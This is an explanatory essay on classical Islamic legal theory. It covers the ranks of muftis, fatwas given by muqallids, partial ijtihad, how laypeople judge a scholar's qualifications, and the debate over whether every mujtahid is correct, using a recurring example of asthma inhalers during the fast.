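Many people who give fatwas do not meet al-Ghazali's standard, and in the twelfth century jurists began to sort them into ranks. The earliest scheme Hallaq found for *Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law* (2001) comes from the Cordoban jurist Ibn Rushd. Jurists in Tangier had asked him what qualifications a mufti needed "in these times of ours", and he replied in 1125 that they do not change with the times.

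Ibn Rushd divided the followers of Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, into three groups. Some had memorised the school's opinions but could not tell strong ones from weak ones, and they were allowed to use what they knew only for themselves. Others could tell the difference and were allowed to give fatwas within the school's existing doctrine, but had to refer unprecedented cases to someone better qualified. The most learned were able to reason directly from the revealed texts, and he gave them the same freedom Malik had had.

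Later jurists deferred more to the founders in their schemes. Ibn al-Salah, a Shafi'i, distinguished an independent mufti from four grades of affiliated mufti who work within a school. Ibn Kamal Pasha (d. 1533), the chief mufti of the Ottoman Empire, listed seven ranks for the Hanafi school. According to Hallaq, the two schemes match up roughly as follows.

| Ibn al-Salah | What this jurist may do | Nearest rank in Ibn Kamal Pasha |
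|---|---|---|
| Independent mufti | Derive rulings from the sources by his own method | 1. Founders of schools |
| Affiliated mufti, grade 1 | Derive rulings from the sources by the founder's method, which he finds convincing | 2. The founder's leading students, who keep his principles but may disagree with his rulings |
| Grade 2 | Work out new rulings from the founder's rulings and principles | 3. Jurists who settle cases the founder never addressed; 4. jurists who resolve ambiguities in existing doctrine |
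| Grade 3 | Defend and refine the school's doctrine, and choose between its opinions | 5. Jurists who decide which of several existing rulings is stronger |
| Grade 4 | Report the school's doctrine and apply it to cases that plainly match | 6. Jurists who can tell authoritative opinions from weak ones |
| Outside the grades | Pass on an exact answer from a reliable book if no mufti is within reach | 7. Poorly trained followers |

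Ibn Kamal Pasha classed everyone from his fourth rank down as a muqallid, including al-Marghinani, the author of one of the most respected Hanafi law books. The ranks describe tasks as much as people. Hallaq points out that Ibn Kamal Pasha placed some jurists in two ranks, and that a scholar who mostly repeated his school's doctrine might still perform ijtihad on an unusual case.

Ibn al-Salah stated that jurists of his first grade have all the qualifications of an independent mufti. But when some Shafi'is claimed that they did not follow al-Shafi'i by taqlid and had simply found his method to be the best, he replied that this was untrue of most of them, because they had not fully mastered the disciplines needed for independent ijtihad. Hallaq finds these two positions hard to reconcile.

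When a mufti of the second grade works out a new ruling from al-Shafi'i's principles, it is also unclear whom a layperson follows in accepting it. Al-Juwayni answered that she follows al-Shafi'i. But many jurists, including Ibn al-Salah and al-Nawawi, thought it wrong to attribute such a ruling to al-Shafi'i, who had never given it. If both views are right, a Shafi'i asthmatic who accepts a ruling on inhalers is following a man who died in the ninth century, though the ruling cannot be attributed to him. Ibn al-Salah saw that the question of whom she follows was connected to the question of attribution. It would seem simpler to accept that she is also relying on the living mufti who worked out the ruling.

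### How a muqallid may give a fatwa

Al-Nawawi wrote that there had been no independent muftis for a long time, though other jurists disputed this. If he was right, either muqallids answered people's questions or hardly anyone did. Several Shafi'i authorities, including al-Juwayni's father, had said that a muqallid may not give fatwas on matters where he is following someone else, but al-Qaffal al-Marwazi allowed it.

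Ibn al-Salah reconciled them by interpreting the prohibition as forbidding a muqallid only from presenting the ruling as his own. The muqallid should say "the school of al-Shafi'i holds such-and-such", unless the context already makes this clear. Ibn al-Salah conceded that such people are not really muftis, but said that jurists came to count them as muftis because they stand in for muftis and do their work.

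The Ibadis seem to have had something like this much earlier. According to Mosbah, their early teacher Abu 'Ubayda authorised some students to give fatwas generally, allowed others to answer only from what they had memorised, and gave a third group no permission.

Among Sunnis, how far a muqallid could go in giving fatwas depended on his ability. A mufti of the fourth grade may go beyond the written doctrine of his school only if he can see without much thought that a new case is the same as an old one or falls under an established rule. Otherwise he must decline to answer. Al-Juwayni thought such a mufti would rarely have to decline, because a school's doctrine already covers almost everything. Inhalers are a good test of this claim. The old books discuss dust and smoke, but muftis disagree about whether using an inhaler breaks the fast, so the match is hardly obvious.

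The rules are stricter for someone who has studied only a book or two. A layperson should first try to reach a qualified mufti, even in another town. If she cannot, she may ask the poorly trained man. He looks for exactly the same case in a reliable book and tells her what it says. If he does not find it, he may not draw an analogy, however confident he feels, because he could not tell if he was wrong.

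A mufti who answers from a book needs a trustworthy copy. If he has only a doubtful one and lacks the skill to check the ruling against the school's principles, he may tell the questioner what he found and where, but may not call it a fatwa. Al-Nawawi added that one or two books are not enough to establish what the school holds, because even ten can agree on a view that most of the school rejects and that may contradict al-Shafi'i's own words. Al-Nawawi hoped his own commentary would save readers from consulting all the others.

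These rules also cover a layperson who has learned one ruling and its proof. Al-Mawardi recorded three opinions on whether she may give others a fatwa on it: yes, no, or only if the proof comes from the Qur'an or the Sunna. Al-Nawawi thought she may not. On his view, an asthmatic who can explain why the Cairo ruling allows inhalers may tell a friend about that ruling, but may not issue a fatwa on it herself.

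### Can a scholar be a mujtahid in one subject?

Al-Nawawi was much more generous to specialists, holding that a scholar who has mastered only the rites of pilgrimage, or only inheritance, may perform ijtihad and give fatwas in that subject. Al-Ghazali had already defended this partial ijtihad. He said that only someone who rules on the whole of the law needs the eight disciplines in full.

His main example is a famous inheritance case. A woman dies leaving a husband, her mother, three half-siblings on her mother's side, and two full brothers and two full sisters. The Qur'an gives the husband one half, the mother one sixth, and the maternal half-siblings one third between them. The full siblings inherit whatever is left over, but

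1/2 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 1,

so nothing is left. 'Umar, the second caliph, at first ruled that they got nothing, although they were more closely related to the dead woman than the half-siblings were. Two years later the same situation came before him, and one of the full siblings asked him to imagine that their father had been a donkey. Would they not still all be children of the same mother? 'Umar changed his mind and let them share. The Companions were divided over which ruling was right.

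Al-Ghazali argued that a jurist deciding between these rulings needs to understand the law of inheritance and the reasons behind it, but not the hadiths about intoxicating drinks or marriage without a guardian, because nothing in the case depends on them. Likewise, a scholar who knows the hadiths on whether a Muslim may be executed for murdering a non-Muslim under Muslim protection can rule on that question without being able to analyse the grammar of the verse on washing before prayer. Al-Ghazali also divided ijtihad by method, so someone skilled in analogy may rule on a question that depends on analogy even if he is weak in hadith.

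Others feared that the parts of the law are too closely connected for a scholar to qualify in only one. Some jurists rejected partial ijtihad altogether. Al-Basri and, later, Ibn al-Sabbagh allowed it only in inheritance, and al-Basri explained that the texts and principles of inheritance are separate from the rest of the law. Al-Ghazali's best-known example also comes from inheritance, so it does little to answer critics who already allowed partial ijtihad there.

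It also contains a connection that he passed over, since the husband takes half of the estate only if he was validly married to the dead woman. If they had married without a guardian, his share might depend on the very hadiths that al-Ghazali considered irrelevant. An inheritance specialist who noticed this could still say how to divide the estate if the marriage was valid, and send the family to another scholar to ask whether it was. His answer would be correct but partial.

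Al-Ghazali answered the general worry by arguing that a jurist needs only the knowledge relevant to the question in front of him. Al-Amidi took the same view, and Hallaq finds that nearly all later Sunni theorists did too. This is reasonable when the other knowledge really is irrelevant, but a specialist may be unaware of relevant material outside his field. The critics get some support from al-Shatibi's description of the law as an integrated whole, in which particular rulings make sense only in light of general principles. The specialist can meet part of this objection by learning legal theory, where jurists study those principles, but he may still miss a relevant hadith on a neighbouring subject.

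As a safeguard, al-Ghazali also required the jurist to be able to tell what he knows from what he does not know, and to stay silent about the latter. To show that silence is no disgrace, he cited a report that Malik, one of the most admired jurists in Islam, was asked forty questions and answered "I don't know" to thirty-six. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, a witness named al-Haytham ibn Jamil instead counts thirty-two such answers out of forty-eight, and in another report Malik is asked perhaps fifty questions and answers none.

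The story shows that a mujtahid need not have an answer to everything. It is weaker support for partial ijtihad, because Malik had the full training and had not reached a conclusion on those questions, whereas a specialist lacks some of the training. Someone with Malik's training may well find it easier to know when to say "I don't know," because he can see where the evidence is insufficient.

Twelver jurists also distinguish complete from partial mujtahids. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports considerable controversy over whether a layperson may follow a partial one. It also says a believer may divide her taqlid among several mujtahids if each is the most learned in a different area. She might, for example, follow one jurist on fasting and another on inheritance.

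## How can a layperson tell who is qualified?

An asthmatic with a legal question about her inhaler needs a scholar because she has not studied law, but for the same reason she cannot test his knowledge of it. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali raised a related objection to his own position. Laypeople go by appearances and may prefer a lesser scholar to a greater one, so if they are allowed to judge scholars without real insight, they should be allowed to judge the legal question in the same way.

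He answered that a layperson can judge a scholar without testing his knowledge, by what people report about him and how other scholars treat him. Al-Alwani calls choosing a scholar an act of ijtihad itself, since the command to ask "the people of remembrance" implies that the questioner must find out who they are. Some legal theorists doubted that untrained people could do this. IslamQA's *How can the ordinary Muslim know who the scholars are?* rejects that view, especially now that education is widespread.

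Jurists worked out the details in writings on the etiquette of muftis and questioners. These writings began as sections of law books. *Tractate of Mohammed al-Destinâî Entitled Âdâb al-Muftîn* lists Ibn al-Salah's book among the first separate works on the subject. Al-Nawawi based his chapter on that book and two earlier treatments.

### What the signs prove

In a passage that *The Humble I* translates, the Hanbali jurist Ibn Hamdan (d. 1295) required a layperson to find out whether a scholar is fit to give fatwas before asking him for one. The layperson may ask someone who is widely known as a mufti, but a scholar's learning or teaching post is not enough.

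Ibn Hamdan also recorded an objection to relying on renown. A report from many people gives knowledge only if it goes back to something they perceived. Thousands may have seen a man answering questions in the mosque, but they have not seen that his answers are right. His fame may even have begun with a deception. Those who raised this objection would rely only on the man's own statement that he is qualified. This seems a weak safeguard, since an impostor would say the same. Al-Nawawi rejected their view. He thought that a man of trusted piety declares himself qualified by giving fatwas in public. On either view, the layperson relies on the scholar's honesty about his own abilities.

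A scholar's reputation is better evidence of his qualifications when it starts among other scholars. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, Malik says that he gave no fatwas until seventy people had testified that he was qualified or, in another version, until he had asked people more learned than himself. Al-Qarafi put the number at forty. Malik also said that a scholar should wait until people consider him qualified. Al-Qarafi took "people" to mean other scholars, and complained that this barrier had broken down in his own day.

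A layperson may also rely on an individual informant. Abu Ishaq al-Shirazi (d. 1083), a leading Shafi'i, accepted the word of one upright person. Al-Ghazali thought one or two might be enough to make a scholar's fitness probable, though he did not rule out requiring a mass report. Ibn al-Salah added that the informant must know enough to tell a scholar from an impostor, because ordinary people are easily taken in. This condition is sensible, but it means the asthmatic has to judge whether her informant knows enough. She is still slightly better off, because far more people can recognise a competent jurist than can do his work, and she may well know one of them.

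Al-Razi and al-Amidi mentioned another sign, that a mufti gives fatwas openly and people agree in consulting him. This shows more than popularity if other jurists are present, because they can spot his mistakes. If he answers questions in a mosque where his colleagues teach, their silence is some evidence that he is qualified. That evidence is weaker if they fear his patron or are too polite to object, and absent if he is the only jurist in town.

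The Humble I ranks the signs of qualification by how much certainty they give. Testimony or a certificate from established scholars comes first, followed by a teaching post at a respected institution, the respect of teachers and peers, general reputation and, last, the word of one trusted person. Ranking a teaching post so high is hard to reconcile with Ibn Hamdan's warning, which the same article quotes. The two are consistent if a post matters only because competent people chose the man who holds it.

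Some signs of qualification, such as good clothes, are easy to fake. In his treatise on fatwas and judgments, al-Qarafi advised muftis to dress well, because people naturally respect outward appearance and will not take guidance from someone they do not respect.

Reluctance to answer may be a better sign that a scholar is qualified. *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* includes a report from Ibn Abi Layla, who had met 120 of the Prophet's Companions from Medina. When someone asked one of them a question, he would pass it to another, who passed it on again, until it came back to the first. Two early scholars said that the people boldest in giving fatwas know the least. Al-Nawawi collected these sayings as advice for muftis, but a layperson can use them too, by noticing whether a scholar ever admits that he does not know.

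A scholar's reputation also depends on who is asked. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi rejected the fatwas of Shi'is who insulted the first generations of Muslims, even if those Shi'is were respected in their own community. Mosbah reports that Ibadi writers wanted a mufti to be known for righteousness by Ibadi standards, although Atfayyish, one of their leading authorities, permitted following a scholar from another school if he was known for knowledge and integrity. A layperson therefore has to decide whose opinion of a scholar counts before she can rely on his reputation.

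### When nobody knows the scholar

Jurists agreed that a layperson may not consult someone she knows to be ignorant. Some allowed her to consult a stranger whose learning she knew nothing about, such as a man in a mosque who looked like a scholar. Al-Ghazali and al-Amidi rejected this, arguing that most people are not scholars, so a stranger probably isn't one either and may know less than she does.

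Al-Ghazali thought that although few people are scholars, almost all scholars are upright, so a layperson who knows that a man is learned has some reason to presume that he is honest. He pointed out that travellers ask the local scholar without demanding proof of his character. He left open the stricter view that she should inquire first in case the man is lying. Al-Nawawi came close to the lenient view, accepting muftis whose private lives nobody has examined. Mosbah's Ibadi sources take the stricter view and require her to ask about a mufti's uprightness whenever it is unclear.

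The argument about learning is hard to fault, but the argument about probity depends on how honest scholars are. Al-Ghazali was not always so confident of their honesty. His best-known book, *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, attacks scholars who use their learning to gain money and rank.

### Choosing a physician

Al-Ghazali argued that a layperson can identify the better scholar in the same way that the father of a sick child can identify the better physician. If the father is not a physician and gives the child medicine on his own judgment, he is negligent and liable for the harm. If he consults a physician, he is not at fault. But if two physicians in the town disagree and he goes against the better one, he is at fault. He can find out which is better without knowing any medicine, from common report, from the lesser physician's deference to the greater, and from other signs that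 make it probable.

His list of indications does not include recovered patients, although they are an obvious reason for a physician's good name. An asthmatic finds out within minutes whether her inhaler has worked, but she will not find out in this life whether her fast was valid. A physician who keeps losing patients may therefore lose his reputation, while a mufti can keep giving wrong answers about fasting without any consequence that his questioners could notice.

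Still, when a patient died, the family could not always tell whether the physician was at fault, and they needed another expert to judge. A historical account on the website of the Bibliotheca Alexandrina describes a physician who left a copy of each prescription with the patient's family. The physician was paid if the patient recovered. If the patient died, the family took the prescriptions to the chief doctor, who decided whether the physician had been negligent. Teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh adds that the official who heard such a complaint could tell the family to claim blood money.

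Patients and questioners therefore both depend largely on what other experts think. A patient's death gives the family a reason to ask for a review, but after a wrong fatwa on fasting, nobody knows there is anything to review. This difference is smaller when a ruling has effects in this world. For example, people could see whether the tax that al-Shatibi approved was meeting the need that justified it.

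Modern writers disagree about how far the comparison with medicine goes. Iqra Online reports that a professor at the University of Isfahan called it a false analogy in an article that drew several responses. Nadwi, in *The Condition of the Mustaftī and the Condition of the Muftī*, accepts medical examples up to a point, since no analogy holds in every respect. He was replying to a questioner who argued that ordinary doctors work from prescriptions while research institutes keep investigating, but that taqlid has eliminated the equivalent of those institutes.

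Al-Ghazali needed the comparison with medicine only to show that an untrained person can sensibly choose an expert on second-hand evidence, which it does adequately. It gives no independent reason to think that muftis are usually right. Patients' recoveries provide at least some evidence that doctors are, but a layperson following a mufti has to rely on the arguments that God permits her to follow one at all.

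### The best scholar or any qualified one

Al-Nawawi reported that the Shafi'is disagreed about whether a layperson must seek out the most learned of several qualified scholars. Ibn Surayj and al-Qaffal al-Marwazi held that she must, because a layperson is able to ask around. The majority let her ask any of the scholars, since all were qualified and the law had already excused her from ijtihad.

Al-Ghazali sided with the majority and cited the practice of the Companions. People asked both the more and the less learned. Nobody told them to ask only Abu Bakr and 'Umar, the first two caliphs, and the more learned did not stop the less learned from giving fatwas.

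Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350), a student of Ibn Taymiyya, drew the opposite lesson from a report about medicine. In a passage translated as *Seek out the Best Physician* (2016), a wounded man summons two physicians and the Prophet asks which of them is more skilled. Ibn al-Qayyim inferred that people should turn to the most skilled in every science and craft, and he applied this to fatwas because the most learned mufti is the likeliest to be right. The report is weak evidence for this, because Zayd ibn Aslam, who transmitted it, was born after the Prophet's death, and because asking who is more skilled does not make it a duty to find out. But the point about likelihood does not depend on the report, and it is a good reason to prefer the better scholar when one knows who he is.

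Under Ibn al-Salah's compromise, a layperson need not search for the best scholar, but if she already knows which of two is more reliable, she must follow him. If one is more learned and the other more pious, she follows the more learned. Twelver jurists generally require her to follow the most learned scholar and have their own tests for identifying him.

Al-Ghazali said that a layperson who gets conflicting answers from two qualified scholars, as she would from Cairo and Amman on inhalers, should go back to both and ask what to do. If they still disagree and she considers them equals, she may choose. If she thinks one is more learned, she must follow him rather than pick the answer she likes. In a fatwa translated on Splendid Pearls, al-Ghazali applied a similar rule to scholars who follow a school. Al-Nawawi listed five opinions on what she should do, including taking the stricter answer,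 taking the easier one and asking a third mufti. He leaned towards letting her choose freely, even between unequal scholars. He contrasted her with a traveller unsure of the direction of prayer, who can be expected to follow the better guide because the signs of direction, unlike those behind a fatwa, are visible.

### Barring and licensing muftis

Because laypeople are easily misled, some jurists wanted the authorities to keep incompetent muftis away from them. Virtual Mosque retells a story about Malik's teacher Rabi'a, whom a visitor found weeping because people were seeking fatwas from those who had no knowledge. In a longer version, Rabi'a adds that some of these muftis deserve prison more than thieves do. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi said the ruler must examine muftis, confirm the fit, stop the unfit, and threaten to punish them if they resumed. Since the ruler cannot judge legal learning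 either, al-Khatib told him to ask trustworthy scholars.

Abu Hanifa generally opposed legal restrictions on free, sane adults, but he made exceptions for the shameless mufti, the ignorant physician and the bankrupt carrier, who takes payment for transport he cannot provide. Customers of all three struggle to detect the problem before it does harm. The Hanafi jurist al-Kasani (d. 1191) explained that the authorities only stop such a mufti from practising. A correct fatwa he gives despite the ban is still valid.

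Ibn Taymiyya also favoured supervision. Ibn al-Qayyim recalled that when someone mockingly asked Ibn Taymiyya whether he had been made market inspector for fatwas, he replied that bakers and cooks had an inspector, so why should fatwas not have one? But the state later used such powers against him. In 1318 the Mamluk sultan forbade him to give fatwas on divorce oaths, where he had departed from the accepted doctrine of the four schools. When he continued, the authorities imprisoned him for about five months, though even his opponents could hardly call him ignorant. Al-Khatib's procedure does little to prevent such misuse, because when a ruler asks the established scholars whom to bar, they may name a gifted dissenter along with the frauds.

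Certificates of learning depend less on rulers. In an *ijaza*, a teacher authorises a student, for example to teach law or give fatwas. According to Mosbah, Ibadi scholars stressed this authorisation and saw it as a religious chain of transmission. An ijaza gives the layperson the name of someone competent who has vouched for the mufti. But she can't assess the teacher's standards any better than she can assess the mufti's knowledge. She also may not realise that some certificates only permit the holder to transmit a particular book.

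Official appointment is the easiest sign to check, but a ruler may appoint a mufti for his loyalty or usefulness rather than his knowledge. The post is better evidence of knowledge if competent scholars helped make the choice. Ibn Kamal Pasha, for example, owed his position as Ottoman chief mufti to the sultan but was also a considerable jurist. Appointment is most doubtful as a sign when the government has a stake in the answer. An appointed mufti has little to gain from the state by allowing or forbidding an inhaler during a fast, but if he approves a new tax, his post gives a layperson a reason to seek a second opinion.

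## Is every qualified jurist right?

A second opinion may contradict the first, as Amman's ruling on inhalers contradicts Cairo's. Some of the most respected Sunni theorists held that if the muftis in both cities are qualified, honest and thorough, neither has to be wrong about what God requires, even though it seems that one of them must be.

Fallibilists (mukhatti'a) hold that God has one ruling on each uncertain question. A mujtahid may fail to find it, but God does not blame him if he made a full effort. Infallibilists (musawwiba) hold that God has no ruling on these questions before ijtihad. Each mujtahid must act on what he finds most probable, so two who disagree can both be correct. Al-Ghazali and the theologian al-Baqillani (d. 1013) held this view.

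The traditional question, whether every mujtahid is correct, obscures the underlying disagreement. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) proposes asking instead whether there is a right answer at all. The Sufi Ibn 'Arabi and two later writers, al-Suyuti and al-Sha'rani, used the slogan "every mujtahid is correct" to argue that there is often more than one correct way to do something, but not all of them were infallibilists. A strict infallibilist thinks there was no right answer until a jurist reached his conclusion, while someone who thinks God approved two ways of praying believes there were already two.

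Infallibilists accepted that jurists can make mistakes. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali says that a jurist who overlooks a text he could have found is wrong, and has sinned if he was careless. A jurist can also get his facts wrong. Living Islam gives an example from al-Qarafi, who knew astronomy. Malik held that when people in one town see the new moon, the month begins everywhere. According to al-Qarafi, he wrongly assumed that the moon becomes visible everywhere at the same time. A jurist who allows inhalers because he believes that none of the medicine reaches the stomach is also mistaken. The two doctrines differ when jurists disagree about whether the trace that does reach it matters.

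### Two travellers and the direction of prayer

Muslims pray facing the Ka'ba, the shrine in Mecca. Suppose two lost travellers have to work out its direction from the wind and the landscape, and they reach different conclusions. Jurists agree that each must pray in the direction he thinks is right, and many add that neither may lead the other in prayer, since each believes the other is facing the wrong way.

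A fallibilist treats this case as a model of all ijtihad. Mecca lies in one direction whatever the travellers think, so at least one of them is facing the wrong way, though both have done their duty. An infallibilist replies that God requires lost travellers only to face the way they believe Mecca lies, and both have done that.

Al-Shafi'i had already used the example in his *Risala*, an early work on legal theory. He wrote that people who disagree about the direction have done what God asked of them, although one of them may be wrong about what is hidden from them. Later writers on both sides claimed that he agreed with them.

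Al-Ghazali accepted that a traveller can miss the Ka'ba. He was willing to call this an error relative to what the traveller was looking for, but not a failure of duty. On uncertain legal questions, however, he thought there was nothing corresponding to the Ka'ba for the jurist to miss. The example therefore cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the law resembles it.

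### Why al-Ghazali thought there was nothing to miss

In *From Norm Evaluation to Norm Construction*, Bou Akl distinguishes two kinds of argument in al-Ghazali, one based on the indeterminacy of the legal texts and the other on the impossibility of the interpreter erring.

The first begins with the definition of a ruling, which for al-Ghazali is God's address to people, telling them what to do. If no text or conclusive proof settles a question, God has not addressed anyone about it, so there is no ruling. He also thought that a text does not bind people it has not reached. The first Muslims prayed towards Jerusalem until God told the Prophet to face Mecca instead. Worshippers at Quba, near Medina, kept facing Jerusalem until someone brought them the news during their prayer, and then they turned round. Al-Ghazali argued that they were not in error before they heard.

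Bouhafa (2021), in *Towards New Perspectives on Ethics in Islam*, cites al-Juwayni's remark that the revealed texts are finite but human actions are infinite. This also seems to help al-Ghazali, because it implies that there will always be cases that no text mentions. But al-Juwayni was defending analogy, and a fallibilist can say that God made analogy available so that jurists could find his rulings on those cases.

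Al-Ghazali's second argument is that probable evidence affects people differently. Abu Bakr gave Muslims equal stipends from the treasury, reasoning that God would reward their religious merit in the next life. 'Umar gave more to those who had done more for Islam, partly to encourage others. Each understood the other's reasons but was not persuaded. Al-Ghazali compared this kind of evidence to a magnet, which attracts iron but not copper. If the answer such evidence supports depends on the person weighing it, neither man misread it.

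The stipends example fits his view well, because the two caliphs were weighing fairness against incentives. Many other disputes look less like a difference in temperament. For example, jurists who argue about whether a hadith is authentic disagree about a historical fact.

### What is the jurist looking for?

A common objection to infallibilism is that a search must be for something. If God has no ruling on inhalers, it is hard to say what a jurist studying the question is trying to find. Hallaq describes legal theory as a method for finding rulings that God has decreed, which fits fallibilism better.

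Al-Ghazali answered with the example of a man deciding whether to travel by sea. The man may go if he thinks he will probably arrive safely, but not if he thinks he will probably drown. Before he forms an opinion, neither ruling applies to him. A jurist's duty likewise depends on the opinion he reaches, and that opinion is what he is seeking.

This explains how a duty can depend on an opinion, but the man's opinion is about the ship and the weather, which may be dangerous even if he thinks they are safe. A jurist who judges that inhalers probably do not break the fast also seems to have an opinion about something, most obviously God's ruling. An infallibilist could say that the opinion is about the evidence, such as whether an inhaler is more like dust or food. But if evidence attracts people in different ways, as al-Ghazali said, it is unclear what makes one likeness closer than another.

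Critics also asked whether infallibilism applies to itself. Fallibilists are qualified scholars too, so if every mujtahid is correct, they must be right to say that some mujtahids are wrong. Al-Ghazali avoided this contradiction by treating the dispute as one of the questions that have a conclusive proof, where only one side can be right, and he declared his opponents mistaken. His position is consistent, but so many able scholars rejected his proof that it is hard to accept it as conclusive.

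### One reward or two

The text fallibilists quoted most often is a hadith in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim. It says that a judge who exerts himself and is right receives two rewards, and one who exerts himself and is wrong receives one. This appears to mean that a mujtahid can be wrong and that God rewards him anyway.

Al-Ghazali offered two ways to read it. On the first, a judge tries to return property to its owner, but lying witnesses may lead him to give it to someone else. He has missed his aim, although he obeyed God by accepting witnesses who seemed upright. On the second, there may be a text on the case that one judge finds and another cannot. The judge who finds it earns an extra reward for ruling by it, but the other has still done all that God required. Neither reading implies that cases without a text have a hidden ruling.

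Both readings are possible, but the hadith's plain wording supports the fallibilists, since it is not limited to cases of false testimony or texts that a judge could not find. The hadith is also evidence against the view of a few early theologians, such as Bishr al-Marisi and al-Asamm, who thought that every legal question has a conclusive proof and that a jurist who misses it sins.

Both sides can find support in the Qur'an's story of David and Solomon, who judged a dispute over sheep that had strayed into a field (21:78–79). God says that he made Solomon understand the case, which suggests that David did not. But the passage also says that God gave both of them judgment and knowledge, and infallibilists asked how David could have judged with knowledge if he was wrong.

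The Companions also spoke as though they could be mistaken. Abu Bakr introduced a ruling on inheritance by saying that if it was right, it came from God, and if wrong, from himself and from Satan. Infallibilists explained such remarks as fear of having overlooked a text or not searched hard enough. But the Companions also criticised one another. Ibn 'Abbas asked whether Zayd did not fear God, because Zayd treated a son's son as a son in inheritance but did not treat a father's father as a father. Ibn 'Abbas seems to have thought that Zayd had reasoned wrongly, not that he had missed a text.

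### The married jurists

Another objection in *al-Mustasfa* concerns a husband and wife who are both mujtahids. The husband, intending divorce, tells his wife, "You are cut off." He holds that a divorce in these words is revocable, so he takes her back during the waiting period without a new contract. She holds that the words ended the marriage at once and that only a new contract could restore it. If both are correct, critics said, the same woman is both lawful and forbidden to the same man.

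Al-Ghazali replied that rulings apply to what people do, so they can differ between people. Lawfulness is not a property of a thing in the way its colour is. Meat from an animal that died naturally is lawful to someone who is starving and forbidden to everyone else. The husband may therefore ask his wife to live with him, and she must refuse.

He also pointed out that fallibilists have the same problem. They agree that each mujtahid must act on his own judgment, so they too must tell the husband that he may ask and the wife that she must refuse. Neither doctrine resolves the couple's disagreement, so they have to go to a judge, whose ruling binds them both.

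I think this second reply answers the practical objection, but the case is still difficult for infallibilists. A fallibilist can say that the couple either are or are not married, even if nobody can be certain which, whereas an infallibilist has to say that the marriage exists for the man but not for the woman. This is harder to accept than meat being lawful to one person and forbidden to another, because marriage is a relationship between two people, and others need to know whether it exists, including any man who would like to marry her.

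### The most fitting answer

Some jurists tried to keep part of each doctrine. They agreed with the infallibilists that God has not ruled on these questions, but held that if he had, he would have given one particular ruling, which they called the "most fitting" (al-ashbah). Some reports attribute this view to Ibn Surayj. On this view, the mujtahid aims at the most fitting answer but has no duty to reach it, so he is still correct if he misses it, although he has fallen short of the best result.

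This gives the jurist something to look for, and it can explain the second reward. Strict infallibilists objected that what God would have ruled is not something he has ruled. It is also unclear why God would have given one answer rather than another. A theologian who believes that God always acts for people's benefit can say that he would have chosen the most beneficial answer. That is harder for members of the Ash'ari theological school, such as al-Baqillani and al-Ghazali, who denied that God has to act in this way. In practice, the middle view is very close to fallibilism, since on both views one answer is better before anyone looks for it.

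### Al-'Anbari and disputes about belief

'Ubayd Allah ibn al-Hasan al-'Anbari (d. 785), the Basran judge who allowed taqlid in theology, also held that every mujtahid is correct in theology. The ninth-century writer Ibn Qutayba reports that al-'Anbari approved of both those who believed in free will and those who believed God determines everything, saying that the first group cleared God of injustice and the second exalted God's power.

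Al-Ghazali considered two readings of al-'Anbari's doctrine. If al-'Anbari meant that God asks people only to do their best and excuses them for false beliefs, this is logically possible, though al-Ghazali thought revelation ruled it out. If he meant that opposing beliefs are both true, it is absurd, because the world cannot be both eternal and created. Wine can be forbidden to one person and lawful to another who would otherwise die of thirst, but whether God exists does not vary from person to person. Al-Ghazali called the doctrine worse than that of the sophists, who at least denied that things have real natures, whereas al-'Anbari accepted that they do and then made those natures depend on people's opinions.

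Sympathetic readers limited al-'Anbari's claim to disputes among Muslims where the texts are ambiguous, such as whether believers will see God in the next life. This makes the claim less shocking but does not remove the contradiction, because believers either will see God or will not.

The rejection of al-'Anbari also shows how far al-Ghazali's infallibilism extends. Al-Ghazali worries that the authority behind an inherited belief may be wrong, but this worry does not apply to a qualified jurist's ruling on an uncertain point of law. The milder idea, that God excuses sincere mistakes about belief, outlived al-'Anbari. The writer al-Jahiz (d. 869) applied it even to non-Muslims who had looked honestly for the truth and not found it. Anchassi and Gleave (2024), in *‘Is Every Mujtahid Correct?’ and the Implications of Holding Incorrect Theological Beliefs*, present a discussion in which the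 Twelver jurist al-Qummi (d. 1816) connects the debate about mujtahids with the fate of such people after death.

### Where each doctrine prevailed

Sources disagree about which doctrine most Sunnis held. Message of Thaqalayn's *Ijtihad Takhtiah or Taswib*, a Shi'i article, says most Sunni scholars are infallibilists. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* says most scholars believed in one correct answer, which nobody could know for certain. The second claim is more plausible. Infallibilism had famous defenders among theologians, which may have made it look more widespread than it was.

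Zysow (2013), in *The Economy of Certainty*, treats infallibilism as a radical way of regaining certainty in a law made up of probable judgments. If God's ruling for a jurist is whatever the jurist finds most probable, he can be sure he has it. As Robert Gleave puts it in the book's foreword, this certainty is "emptied of singular content", because a jurist with the opposite view is just as certain. Infallibilism also adds less certainty than it seems to, because a fallibilist can accept al-Razi's explanation of how any mujtahid can be certain that he must act on his judgment.

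Local conditions may also have mattered. According to Gleave's summary of Zysow, fallibilism had the advantage in Central Asia, where nearly everyone was Hanafi, and infallibilism survived in more mixed regions. A fallibilist could accept that other schools existed without conceding they were right. The Hanafi jurist Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563) passed on a formula for this attitude: our school is right but may be wrong, and our opponents' school is wrong but may be right.

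At least one ruler found infallibilism useful. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Abu 'Abd Allah al-Mahdi (d. 970), an imam of the Zaydis, another Shi'i community, governed people near the Caspian Sea who followed two different earlier imams on points of law. He calmed the unrest between them by invoking the doctrine, since it meant neither group had to admit that its imam had been mistaken.

### Why Twelvers are fallibilists

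Early Twelver theorists had a particular reason to reject infallibilism. They claimed that the Imams had left them a law based on certainty, while Sunni mujtahids produced many conflicting rulings. Calling all those rulings correct looked like an excuse for the conflict. It also left an infallible Imam little to teach, since there would be no single answer for him to know.

Twelvers kept this position after they accepted ijtihad. Encyclopaedia Iranica explains that they distinguish actual rules, which God has laid down for every possible question, from ostensible rules, which mujtahids reach. The hidden Imam knows the actual rules. A mujtahid usually cannot tell whether his conclusion matches them, but he and his followers must act on it. So when al-Sistani and al-Najafy disagree about a mist inhaler, a Twelver believes that at least one of them has missed the actual rule.

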